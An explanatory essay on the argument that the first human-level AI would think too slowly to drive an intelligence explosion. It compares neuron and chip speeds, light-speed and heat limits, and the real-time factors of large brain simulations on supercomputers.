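# Whether human-level AI could run as fast as a brain, and what its speed means for an intelligence explosion

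## The argument that the first human-level AI would think too slowly

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI improves AI, with each generation arriving faster or improving more than the last. The idea dates from the 1960s, and people still disagree about whether it could happen and how quickly. The first human-level AI (AI that can do the intellectual work of a capable person, at whatever speed) might be very slow, since computers have often needed minutes or hours to simulate one second of activity in a network of brain cells. Some sceptics argue that an AI that slow could hardly improve itself faster than human researchers were already improving it.

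A user called jpaulson made a short version of this objection in *The first AI probably won't be very smart* (2014), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, with trillions of connections between them, and jpaulson argued that computers won't be able to simulate all that efficiently for a long time unless there is some "shortcut" to intelligence. As evidence, jpaulson linked to an io9 news article, *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity*, about a Japanese supercomputer that ran a network roughly 1% the size of the brain's. Forty minutes is 2,400 seconds, so this "AI" (the quotation marks are jpaulson's) would think 2,400 times slower than a person and take a hundred days to do an hour's thinking.

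The post had two more arguments. The first is that being able to read your own source code doesn't mean you can improve it. The second is that self-improvement isn't like compound interest, because the easy ideas are found first and later ones get harder to find. Neither depends on how fast AI thinks, so the speed argument has to be judged on its own.

### What the objection is aimed at

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine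 the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine starts well above human level, while jpaulson was writing about AI that has only just reached it. But Good thought that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

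Good also shared some of the later sceptics' assumptions. He thought the first such machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Because the brain does far more things at once than any computer of his day could, he concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" as well. He said "probably" because neurons are unreliable, and a machine made of reliable parts might need fewer operations. He pictured a machine rather like a brain and still expected an intelligence explosion, taking it for granted that engineers would build suitable hardware.

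### The argument in steps

jpaulson's version is only a few sentences long, and some of the reasoning is left for the reader to fill in. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Human-level AI needs brain-like computation, in something like the quantity that a brain performs.
2. Computers run that kind of computation far more slowly than a brain does.
3. So the first human-level AI will think far more slowly than a person.
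4. An AI that thinks that slowly cannot improve AI faster than human researchers do.
5. So there will be no intelligence explosion, or only a late one, after the hardware has caught up.

The argument rests on three claims about the world, each of which could be false even if the others were true: AI must compute the way a brain does, hardware is slow at computing that way, and a slow thinker is a slow researcher. The other two lines follow from these. jpaulson offered evidence only for the second claim, hedged the first with the word "shortcut", and left the third unstated, presumably because it seemed too obvious. The example of the clerks below should show that it isn't obvious.

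The argument also assumes that the software for human-level AI will arrive when hardware is barely able to run it. Hardware keeps changing, so the speed of the first human-level AI depends on when somebody works out how to write it. If the software comes early, the AI will run slowly, but if it comes late, hardware may have improved for years and the AI could be fast from the start. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected the hardware to come first. According to Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, Kurzweil predicted computers with the power of a brain for 2020 and human-like AI for 2030, which leaves a decade for hardware to improve in between.

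Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, thought those dates far too early. He compared a neuron, stage by stage, with the artificial neural networks that computers use to recognise images, and concluded that a single neuron does about as much processing as a small network. On that basis he argued that a technological singularity (roughly, the runaway change that an intelligence explosion would bring) is unlikely this century, which is a much stronger conclusion than jpaulson's. He also dismissed the kind of evidence jpaulson relied on. He pointed out that a brain simulation can produce activity that looks like recordings from a brain without anyone knowing what the signals mean or what they are for, and he called such simulations "unreliable evidence for predicting the progress in AI".

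He also thought that simulations leave out much of what neurons do, so a faithful copy of a brain would run even slower. If he is right, the figure of 2,400 is too low for a faithful copy and not much use as an estimate for an AI.

### What the commenters said back

The discussion under jpaulson's post covered most of the ground that people have gone over since. One commenter brought up Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to hold twice as many transistors every couple of years. An AI that matches a person today would run at double human speed in 18 months, the commenter wrote, even if nobody improved the software, and that might be enough for a slow-moving explosion. jpaulson replied that the first AI with human-level thought would more likely be 100 times slower than a person, that Moore's law would probably run out before AI arrived, and that by then it was supplying more processor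 cores and not faster ones. (A hundred is a good deal milder than 2,400. jpaulson gave no calculation for either the new figure or the change.)

The answer was that more cores are fine because the brain is also parallel. Its neurons all work at the same time, so a program modelled on it should divide well among many processors.

Another commenter thought a mind running at a fifth of human speed or less wouldn't count as "human-level", since you couldn't really hold a conversation with it. That is a fair point about the term. If the definition includes speed, the first human-level AI can't be slow, but a slower system with the same abilities will have come earlier under another name, and we can still ask what that system could do.

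The strongest reply came from a commenter who argued that simulating a brain takes much more computing than running the brain's own algorithms would, just as simulating a chip's silicon takes far more than running the chip's program directly. And the brain's algorithms are probably not the best available. Another commenter observed that people need minutes to multiply 3,967,274 by 18,574,819, despite all the computing power in their heads. jpaulson called it a bold claim, given that nobody understood "the algorithms used by the brain". Nobody did, but the 2,400 figure applies only to imitating neurons on one machine in one year. Not knowing how much computing another method of thinking would need is no reason to assume that it would need the same amount.

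By the end, the two sides disagreed less than it had seemed. jpaulson wrote that the point was only that superhuman intelligence "will probably not appear as a sudden surprise". A regular on the forum had already said that many people there found an explosion lasting years quite plausible.

### Neurons, spikes and the real-time factor

The supercomputer behind the 2,400 figure was imitating neurons, nerve cells that receive signals from other neurons and send out their own. A neuron's signal is a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along a fibre called the axon. At the ends of the axon's branches, the pulse triggers the release of chemicals, which drift across a tiny gap and latch onto the next cell. The chemicals open channels that let charged particles into the receiving neuron, which fires its own spike when enough positive charge builds up. The contact point between the two cells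 is called a synapse. Dettmers says a typical neuron in the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, has between 5,000 and 15,000 synapses.

A brain simulation is a computer model of many neurons connected like this. It need not copy any actual brain or do anything intelligent. A simulation faithful enough to reproduce the behaviour of a particular brain is called a whole brain emulation. The supercomputer's network is not one, since its connections were placed at random. In a simple simulation, each model neuron adds up its incoming charge, lets some of it leak away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The computer advances the whole network by a short time step, delivers the spikes, and repeats.

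The standard measure of how fast it gets through this is the real-time factor. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, define it as

real-time factor = time on the wall clock ÷ biological time simulated

A factor of 1 means the simulation runs in real time. A higher factor means it runs slower, so a simulation that takes 40 minutes to cover one second has a factor of 2,400. A lower factor means it runs faster, so 0.05 is twenty times faster than real time. Some engineers invert the ratio, which matters when comparing figures. *Closed loop interactions between spiking neural network and robotic simulators* (2016) divides simulated time by clock time, so a larger number there means a faster simulation.

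Senk and colleagues also warn against confusing speed with speedup. Speedup is how many times sooner a job finishes when many processors share it than when one does it alone. If a job would take one processor 40,000 minutes and takes a large machine 40, the speedup is 1,000. But if the job was to simulate one second of brain activity, the large machine still ran 2,400 times slower than the brain.

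More hardware alone doesn't fix that, partly because the computer has to simulate time in very small steps. In the kind of simulation that Senk and colleagues describe, it updates the network at least every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. One second of activity therefore takes at least 10,000 updates, which have to happen in order because each neuron's next state depends on its last one. To run in real time, the machine must finish each update within 0.1 milliseconds, including the time the processors spend passing spikes to one another. Extra processors can share the work inside each update, but they can't start an update before the previous one is finished. The commenter who said that the brain is parallel was right about its billions of neurons, but adding cores doesn't reduce the number of updates that have to run in sequence.

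### A thousand slow clerks

Speed here can mean serial speed or throughput. Serial speed is how quickly one AI completes a chain of steps, each of which depends on the result of the previous one. Throughput is the total work done per second across everything running in parallel.

Suppose one office has a thousand slow clerks, who each take 100 minutes to do a sum, and another has one fast clerk, who takes a minute. If both offices get a thousand unrelated sums, the slow clerks do one each and finish in 100 minutes, while the fast clerk needs nearly 17 hours. If each sum instead begins with the answer to the previous one, the fast clerk still needs nearly 17 hours, but the slow office needs about 69 days. Only one of its clerks can work at a time, so hiring more would not make it faster.

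Together, the slow clerks have ten times the throughput of the fast one but only a hundredth of the serial speed, so which office is faster depends on the work.

Latency is the delay between starting an operation and having its result, and it can be long even when throughput is high. Engineers who need a computer to respond to a living body set separate limits on the two. *Realtime-Capable Hybrid Spiking Neural Networks for Neural Decoding of Cortical Activity* (2025), which deals with small networks that interpret brain signals, counts a network as fast enough only if its delay is at most 100 milliseconds and it runs at least 10 times a second. A network that produced ten readings a second, each two seconds out of date, would meet the throughput limit but not the latency limit. Latency matters most in a chain of operations, where each step must wait for the result of the one before.

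Whether a slow AI could improve AI faster than people do depends partly on how well research divides into separate jobs. If research is mostly a long chain of thoughts, a mind running 100 times slower than a person's is close to useless for it. But a thousand such minds could get through as much as ten people who never sleep if the work can be split among them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the total research effort of all AI systems with that of all human researchers, so the speed of any single system is only one factor.

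Sceptics can reasonably reply that running many slow copies requires hardware for each one. A commenter under jpaulson's post suspected that the first human-level AI would need all of its hardware's processing speed just to reach human level. If it fills one of the largest computers in the world, there is no room for a second copy, so total throughput is low as well as serial speed. The amount of hardware each copy needs therefore matters a great deal, and the real-time factor doesn't measure it. Two simulations can both run 100 times slower than real time even if one needs a single chip and the other needs a building full of hardware.

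### Three measures of an AI's speed

People who argue about how fast AI thinks tend to reach for one of three numbers, and the numbers aren't interchangeable.

The real-time factor only makes sense for a simulation of something biological. It would be the right measure for a whole brain emulation, because the simulated person would need the usual amount of simulated time for everything. A task that takes a person an hour would take the emulation 100 days at a factor of 2,400, a little over four days at 100, and five hours at 5. A language model has no real-time factor, because it doesn't simulate any biological time to divide its running time by.

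The speed of a language model is usually given in tokens per second. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. Normally, each forward pass (one run through the network) produces one token, which the next pass needs as input, so the rate within a single conversation is a serial speed. A company may instead quote throughput, which is the total for all the conversations its chips are handling. A throughput of 50,000 tokens a second could come from a thousand conversations at 50 each. Neither figure measures how fast the model thinks, because a model writing 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, far more than anyone can say aloud, but may write thousands of words working through steps that an expert would skip.

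That leaves the plainest measure, which is how long the AI takes to finish a task that takes a person an hour. It can come out quite differently from the token rate. Suppose one model writes 100 tokens a second and needs 360,000 of them to fix a bug, while another writes only 20 a second and needs 12,000. The first takes an hour, the same as the person. The second is done in ten minutes, at a fifth of the token rate. Add the waiting, for a program to compile or a test to run, and the two drift further apart. (The hour here is the person's time. When a developer reports that a model can do "hour-long tasks", that is a statement about difficulty, and the model itself may need two minutes or most of a day.)

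Task time is the closest of the three to what the sceptic is worried about, because research consists of tasks. jpaulson treated the real-time factor of a network that wasn't performing any task as a speed of thought. That would be fair for an AI that works by emulating a brain, but any other kind of AI has to be timed while it does the work.

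## Neurons, transistors and the claim that AI could think a million times faster

jpaulson expected the first human-level AI to think a hundred or even thousands of times slower than a person. Other writers expect the opposite, and some of them talk about AI that thinks a million times faster. They start from the fact that neurons are extremely slow compared with transistors, the microscopic switches inside a chip. They are right about that, but it doesn't get them as far as a million.

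### How fast a neuron works

A spike lasts a few milliseconds, according to Scientific American's *How Nerve Cells Communicate*, so a neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second. Philosophy notes from the University of Hong Kong put the maximum between 100 and 1,000 changes of state a second. Most neurons fire far less often. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the average in the mammalian cortex, the brain's outer layer, at a few spikes a second. The cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain fire about 50 times a second when the stimulus is strong.

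Spikes also take time to travel. PsyPost's *It feels instantaneous but how long does it really take to think* gives speeds of 70 to 120 metres per second for the thick, insulated fibres that link the spinal cord to the muscles, and only 0.5 to 2 for the thin, bare fibres that carry pain. A spike covers 10 centimetres in a millisecond at 100 metres per second, but takes a tenth of a second at 1 metre per second. Each synapse adds roughly half a millisecond or more while the chemicals cross the gap.

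All this makes people slow to react. An adult takes about 0.2 seconds to respond to something seen, according to *There Are Conscious and Unconscious Agendas in the Brain*, and about 60 milliseconds of that pass before the signal excites the visual cortex. Part of the delay is in the eye. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences says the retina needs tens of milliseconds to turn light into neural activity, while the auditory nerve can respond to sound in a few milliseconds or less.

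### The hundred-step argument

If neurons are this slow and people still react within half a second, the brain can't be performing many steps in a row. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made this argument in 1982. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986), Feldman wrote that human reactions take a few hundred milliseconds over a wide range of tasks, about 100 times as long as one neuron takes to switch.

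The exact number of steps depends on the neuron. At 100 steps a second, half a second allows 50, and at 1,000 a second it allows 500, so a hundred steps of about 5 milliseconds each is a fair round figure. That has to be enough for feats like returning a tennis serve. According to Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient*, a professional player can follow a serve at 160 miles per hour, get to the right spot and hit the ball back within a few hundred milliseconds.

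Feldman concluded that the brain can't work like an ordinary computer program, which would need far more steps. The brain has to do an enormous amount in each step, with huge numbers of neurons working at once. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the same point about vision. The visual cortex has billions of neurons, so seeing something may well take billions of operations, but a billion of them can't happen one after another.

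The notes from the University of Hong Kong point out that what counts as one step is debatable. Printing a document is one step if you count the click, but many if you count the letters. Similarly, a neuron adding up 10,000 inputs could count as taking one step or thousands. The hundred-step figure therefore measures the length of the sequence, but not the amount of work done in each step.

A short chain of steps makes a fast machine easier to build. The simulations that Senk and colleagues describe need at least 5,000 updates to cover half a second, because they have to time every spike accurately. A machine that carried out the brain's hundred steps directly, without simulating the inside of each neuron, would need one fiftieth as many steps. At a microsecond per step, it would do half a second's worth of thinking in a tenth of a millisecond, 5,000 times faster than the brain.

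### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister reviewed most of a century's measurements of the speed of whole people and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Their simplest example is a typist copying a manuscript. A good typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist processes about 10 bits a second. Typing slows sharply when the letters are random. To rule out fingers as the bottleneck, they turned to people who memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. The champion at memorising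 a shuffled pack of cards reached nearly 18 bits a second.

Ten bits a second is a very rough figure. The activities they list range from about 5 bits a second, for memorising binary digits, to about 30 to 50 for recognising objects. But even 50 is tiny compared with what comes in through the senses. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. A single neuron in the cortex can send about 10, the same as the estimate for a whole person.

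This measures only how much information it takes to pick out one action from all the possible ones, not the speed of thought. A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes and then chooses among 32 legal moves has produced 5 bits, or about 0.004 bits a second, despite clearly doing a lot of thinking. The measure can also overstate thinking. By the arithmetic used for the typist, a program that writes 75 words a second produces 375 bits a second, even if every sentence is rubbish.

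The estimate also applies mainly to deliberate activity. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the unconscious control of movement accounts for most of the information a person handles. But Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines new study* (2025).

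Slow neurons aren't enough to explain why people think so slowly. Zheng and Meister point out that the senses handle thousands of signals in parallel, while people follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider their possible moves one after another. Yet a realistic model of a decision-making circuit needed just 2,000 neurons, so the brain should have room for a great many such circuits. Meister told Scientific American that the reason people can't have a thousand thoughts in parallel is "a deep mystery". A machine might not have this limit, and it could then have a much higher throughput than a person even if each of its thoughts took just as long. Zheng and Meister expect machines to work at thousands of bits a second.

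### Where the million comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. The usual argument that such a system is possible is that a neuron can do something about a thousand times a second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, so the chip is a million times faster. Comparing signal speeds gives a similar answer, since signals travel through a computer at around 200 million metres per second, two million times faster than through a good nerve fibre.

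Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the intelligence explosion since the 1990s, is the best-known source of the clock argument. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he compared processors running at a billion ticks a second with brains running at 1 to 100. The only thing holding the processors back, in his view, was that they weren't running the brain's algorithms. (This account of the debate comes from a LessWrong discussion, and the next part of this section is about the post that started it.)

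Yudkowsky made a more careful version of the claim in his 2013 paper, where he compared how many events can happen one after another, each depending on the last. If people had been talking for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about a trillion remarks long. A processor from 2013 can fit a hundred times as many events into a day. But he admitted that each of these events is very simple, and by then he no longer thought that faster hardware would be a key factor in an intelligence explosion. He expected more from better algorithms, partly because the serial speed of chips had hardly improved since 2004.

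In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) proposed a speedup much smaller than a millionfold. They imagined a machine that works the way the brain does, with its parts exchanging signals once every millisecond. They thought that replacing fluid-filled nerve fibres with silicon and copper should make it at least 1,000 times faster. At that speed, they argued, an AI scientist could go from high-school physics to relativity in a day.

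### What a clock tick measures

Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, called the comparison between clock ticks and neurons misleading. The clock is a regular signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. At a billion ticks a second, each tick lasts a nanosecond, and hardly anything useful happens in that time. On the A100, an Nvidia graphics chip widely used for AI, fetching a number takes about 30 ticks from the nearest store of memory and 200 to 350 from the next nearest.

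Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. An A100 needs at least about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks of its clock, to multiply two matrices, however small. If the matrices are big enough to make good use of the chip, multiplying them takes about 100 microseconds, or 140,000 ticks. A language model has to do around 200 of these larger multiplications in a row to produce a token, so Erdil roughly estimated that one forward pass takes 20 milliseconds.

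The speed advantage is therefore much smaller than a million. If a step in the brain takes 5 milliseconds, an efficient matrix multiplication is 50 times faster, and the smallest possible one is about 1,100 times faster. This comparison is still not quite fair, because nobody knows how many matrix multiplications are equivalent to one step in a brain. A commenter pointed out that the interval between a neuron's spikes doesn't correspond to any useful piece of thinking. Erdil agreed, and considered this another reason not to compare brain steps with matrix multiplications.

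Clock speed does matter for a given circuit. Another commenter observed that if you slow a circuit's clock by a factor of a thousand, the circuit takes exactly a thousand times longer to do its job. But clock speed is a poor guide when comparing two circuits that work in completely different ways. One participant rejected the calculation that divides one speed by the other, but still expected AI to someday do the work of a start-up founder 10 to 100 times faster than a person, from reading up on tax law to redesigning the product. Erdil said he would probably agree that some AI system could do any given task that much faster, but he didn't think clock speed would be the reason.

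### One multiplier for every connection

A chip like the A100 is slow partly because it has far fewer multipliers than a large network has connections, so it has to reuse them and keep fetching new numbers for them from memory. The brain has a separate synapse for every connection. An engineer who works on AI chips asked in the comments what would happen if a machine also had separate hardware for each connection.

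The engineer started with the H100, the A100's successor. Its clock runs at 1.755 billion ticks a second, and its advertised performance equals 563,818 multiplications per tick, so it effectively has that many multipliers. GPT-3.5, the example in the comment, was supposed to have 175 billion connections. A machine with one multiplier for each connection would need 310,384 times as much silicon as an H100, but it could send a new set of signals through every connection at every tick. The engineer assumed that the brain runs at one or two thousand steps a second and concluded that the machine would be about a million times faster.

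That is a best case. In a later comment, the engineer allowed ten ticks for each layer of the network, because the machine also has to add up the results and pass them on. At the H100's clock speed, that is about 175 million layers a second, or 175,000 times the brain's thousand steps a second.

The bigger problem is size. Erdil imagined a machine with a million billion multipliers, ten times Zheng and Meister's estimate of the number of synapses in a brain. Laid out flat, its silicon would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light needs several microseconds to cross something that big, so a clock that kept the whole machine in step could tick only about 300,000 times a second. That is 300 times faster than a brain running at a thousand steps a second, far short of a million times faster.

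### How long a signal takes to cross the machine

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. The table gives the maximum speedup over the brain for machines of three sizes, assuming a signal has to cross the whole machine once per step and the brain takes a millisecond per step.

| Width of the machine | Time for light to cross it | Crossings per second | Highest possible speed relative to a brain |
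|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 0.33 nanoseconds | 3 billion | 3 million times |
| 10 metres | 33 nanoseconds | 30 million | 30,000 times |
| 1 kilometre | 3.3 microseconds | 300,000 | 300 times |

Real signals travel through a wire or glass fibre at only about two thirds of the speed of light. If a step requires a request and an answer, signals also have to cover the distance twice. Together, these two corrections divide the last column by three, leaving a million, 10,000 and 100.

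But a signal doesn't have to cross the whole machine at every step. The engineer replied that the machine would use thousands of small chips, each with its own clock, rather than one giant chip with one clock. The chips for each layer would sit next to the chips for the following layer. The GPT-3.5 machine would need about 310 square metres of silicon, so if it had a hundred layers, each would fill a patch less than 2 metres across. A signal in a fibre covers 2 metres in about 10 nanoseconds, which would allow 100,000 times the speed of the brain. Erdil answered that the delays between regions still add up, because each token has to pass through all the layers in order. He was right, but delays also add up in the brain, where they are much longer.

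### Heat

Every operation uses energy, and the energy ends up as heat. A machine that does the same work a thousand times faster gives off a thousand times as much heat each second, unless engineers reduce the energy each operation uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, and Erdil estimated that it does about as much arithmetic as a brain, although estimates of the brain's arithmetic vary enormously. On his figures, a mind running a million times faster than a person would need 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station.

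Heat is even harder to remove from a small machine. One commenter estimated that a desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre of chip. A solid 10-centimetre cube of such chips would give off a megawatt and have no room inside for coolant. At 700 watts for each brain's worth of arithmetic, a megawatt is enough to run one mind about 1,400 times faster than a person. The speed of light would allow a cube that size to run a thousand times faster than that, so heat is the tighter limit. Spreading the chips out makes them easier to cool, but signals then have further to travel.

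The commenter was more optimistic, reasoning that a brain gives off only about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre and chips already give off 100,000 times as much, so the same computations could presumably run much faster in silicon. That only follows if silicon uses about as little energy per computation as neurons do, and on Erdil's figures an H100 uses 35 times as much power as a brain for the same amount of arithmetic.

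There is plenty of room for improvement, at least in principle. *Variational Principle of Least Psychomotor Action* gives the lowest possible energy for processing one bit as 0.693 *kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. On Erdil's figures, an H100 spends about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules on each operation, over 200 million times as much. (An operation handles many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but it is still huge.)

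Limited energy may also be why neurons are slow. Xie and Alanwar cite research showing that neurons in the human cortex spend 35 times as much energy on communicating as on computing, and that the energy an axon needs rises with the square of its transmission rate. A brain has to run on the energy from food, so it does best to send few signals and send them slowly, whereas a data centre has a much bigger energy budget.

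### Would it be a coincidence?

Loosemore and Goertzel thought it very unlikely that physics would limit silicon to the speed of a brain. Neurons are slow because evolution had to build them out of fluid-filled tubes and slow molecular gates. Delays from the speed of light are a separate limit. For silicon to be no faster than the brain, the two limits would have to take effect at the same speed by coincidence.

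The arithmetic supports the claim. A spike in a fast nerve fibre takes a millisecond to travel 10 centimetres, while light travels 300 kilometres in the same time. A machine would have to be the size of a small country before light-speed delays slowed it to the pace of a brain.

But this doesn't settle the argument with jpaulson, who was talking about the first human-level AI and the computers that people will have when it arrives. That AI could easily turn out to be slow without any coincidence. Developers try out an idea as soon as they have a computer that can run it at a bearable speed, and they don't wait for one that can run it a thousand times faster. Chess went roughly this way. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Erdil said that programs on ordinary computers could play that well too, but only with vastly more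 time per move than a person gets. (Another commenter doubted even that, since home computers had so little memory and each further move of look-ahead takes so much more work.)

Yudkowsky also wrote that if the first AI already used a large share of the world's computing power, it might think more slowly than a person overall, though presumably not so slowly that its programmers would get too bored to work on it. He thought even this AI should be fast at some tasks, such as arithmetic.

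As far as physics goes, a brain-like machine could run thousands of times faster than a brain, and perhaps a hundred thousand times faster with enough silicon and electricity. The engineer who proposed the tennis court of silicon didn't expect anyone to build it, because companies can make much more money from slower machines that share their hardware. Some machines, such as the BrainScaleS chips developed in Heidelberg, already run faster than living neurons, but their networks are tiny compared with a brain.

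## Brain simulations on supercomputers and how much slower than life they run

A machine that works like a brain could in principle run much faster than one, but the supercomputers that have simulated billions of neurons have nearly always run slower. The slowest run took 50 days to simulate one second of activity, while a more recent simulation the size of a human brain took just over a minute. These machines have more arithmetic capacity than they need, and spend most of their time finding data in memory and passing very small messages.

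### One step of a simulation

A supercomputer consists of thousands of separate computers, or nodes, joined by a fast network. A brain-sized model is too big for any single node, so engineers divide its neurons among many nodes. In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) spread 86 billion model neurons, about as many as a person has, over 14,012 graphics chips (GPUs), or about 6 million neurons per GPU. Their program advances the whole network by one simulated millisecond at a time, and each step has three stages.

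In the first stage, every GPU works out a new voltage for each of its neurons. Leaving out some details of the synapses, the formula is

new *V* = *V* + (Δ*t* ÷ *C*) × (*I* − *g* × (*V* − *E*))

Here *V* is the neuron's voltage, *I* is the current coming in from other neurons, and *E* is the voltage at which the neuron rests. The leak, *g*, pulls the voltage back towards *E*. *C* is the charge needed to change the voltage by one volt, and Δ*t* is the length of the time step. If the new voltage is above the threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage drops back.

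Next, each GPU lists the neurons that have just fired and sends the list to the GPUs that hold their target neurons. The lists are short, because a neuron that fires 7 times a second is silent in more than 99% of the steps. Even so, about 600 million of the 86 billion neurons fire in an average step.

Delivery comes last. For each spike, the receiving GPU looks up which of its own neurons the sender connects to and how strongly, and adds that amount to their incoming current. With roughly 560 synapses per neuron, 600 million spikes mean more than 300 billion of these small additions. The totals go into *I* for the next step, so no GPU can move on until it has every list that concerns it. (The program saves some time by delivering spikes between neurons on the same GPU while it waits for the other lists.)

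To keep up with life, the machine would have to do all of this in a millisecond. It takes 65.

### Where the time goes

Arithmetic accounts for hardly any of those 65 milliseconds. The machine can theoretically do 126 million billion operations a second. If updating a neuron takes 50 operations, a generous estimate for the formula above, updating 86 billion neurons a thousand times would take about 34 milliseconds, and delivering the spikes would add a few more. If arithmetic were the only work, the machine would simulate a second of brain activity in about 40 milliseconds, 25 times faster than life, instead of the 65 seconds it actually takes.

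Lu and colleagues also measured that each GPU performed only 2 to 5 billion operations a second while adding up incoming spikes, out of a possible 9 trillion. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a newer supercomputer in Shenzhen, and reached only about 1% of its nodes' peak arithmetic speed.

One cause is that chips fetch numbers from memory in blocks. This is fast when the chip needs the whole block, as it does when multiplying matrices. But a spike's targets are scattered across memory, so the chip may have to fetch a new block for each target and use only one number from it, for a single addition.

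Reading large amounts of memory can also slow a simulation. Each GPU in Digital Twin Brain has 16 gigabytes of memory and can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so reading all of it once takes 16 milliseconds. A program that did this at every 1-millisecond step would run 16 times slower than life, not counting the time spent sending messages. A well-written program skips idle synapses, but it then has to read from scattered places in memory, which is also slow.

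Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*, rewrote NEST, a widely used simulation program, to store synapses more compactly and make room for larger networks. When they ran the same networks in the old and new versions, with the same neurons, steps and activity, the new version was also usually faster, especially on large machines. They concluded that jumping around in memory had been taking up an important part of the running time.

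LineShine ran its model as about 295,000 separate processes, and each had to send its spikes to an average of 19,000 others. The average message was only 357 bytes. Network links work well with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so messages that small use less than a tenth of a link's capacity.

Feng and colleagues got round some of this by bundling messages that were heading the same way. They also used the time spikes take to travel along a nerve fibre. Their model copies these delays, which average about 76 steps, so most spikes don't need to be delivered right away. The program sends the urgent ones first and uses any spare capacity to send the others early. This made the whole simulation between 1.6 and 3.6 times as fast as with standard methods. Kunkel and colleagues used delays more simply. Their processors updated the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds, but spikes took 1.5 milliseconds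 to arrive, so the processors exchanged them only once every 15 steps.

These machines are slowed by the number of messages they have to send and because every processor has to wait for the slowest one. In one test by Lu and colleagues, the busiest GPU took 1.6 times as long as the average one. The distance between nodes isn't the limit, since a message makes one hop across LineShine's network in about a microsecond, and more than 90 hops would fit into a step of 0.1 milliseconds.

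### From fifty days to about a minute

In 2005, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons with almost a million billion synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days, which is 4.3 million times slower than real time.

IBM set several of the next records, which Lu and colleagues list in a survey of earlier work. In 2009, its researchers ran a model of a cat's visual cortex with 1.6 billion neurons. They reported that it ran 643 times slower than life when neurons fired an average of one spike per second, and that the slowdown grew in proportion to the firing rate. At 5 spikes per second, it would have been more than 3,000 times slower. In 2012, they used a program called Compass to simulate an array of IBM's brain-inspired chips, with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses. That simulation ran 388 times slower than life.

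The run behind jpaulson's figure came a year later, on the K computer in Kobe. According to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), it simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, and took 40 minutes on 82,944 processors. Kunkel and colleagues later simulated a slightly larger network, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, at nearly the same real-time factor.

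Later simulations on the K computer did better. Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki (2019), in *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, simulated 6 billion neurons, more than a third as many as the human cortex has, at 322 times slower than life. Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020), in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, simulated a cerebellum of 68 billion neurons at 416 times slower than life. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps to control movement and contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, though most of them have few connections.

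Digital Twin Brain reduced the slowdown to a factor of 65, with neurons firing about 7 times a second. The factor rose to 78.8 at 15 spikes a second and to 118.8 at 30. The simulation took less than twice as long with more than four times as many spikes, because the GPUs have to update every neuron whether it fires or not.

In 2025, a Japanese and American team simulated a mouse's cortex on Fugaku, K's successor. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the model had almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It was far smaller than the human-sized models, but it simulated each neuron's branches and the electrical signals flowing along them. Simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds.

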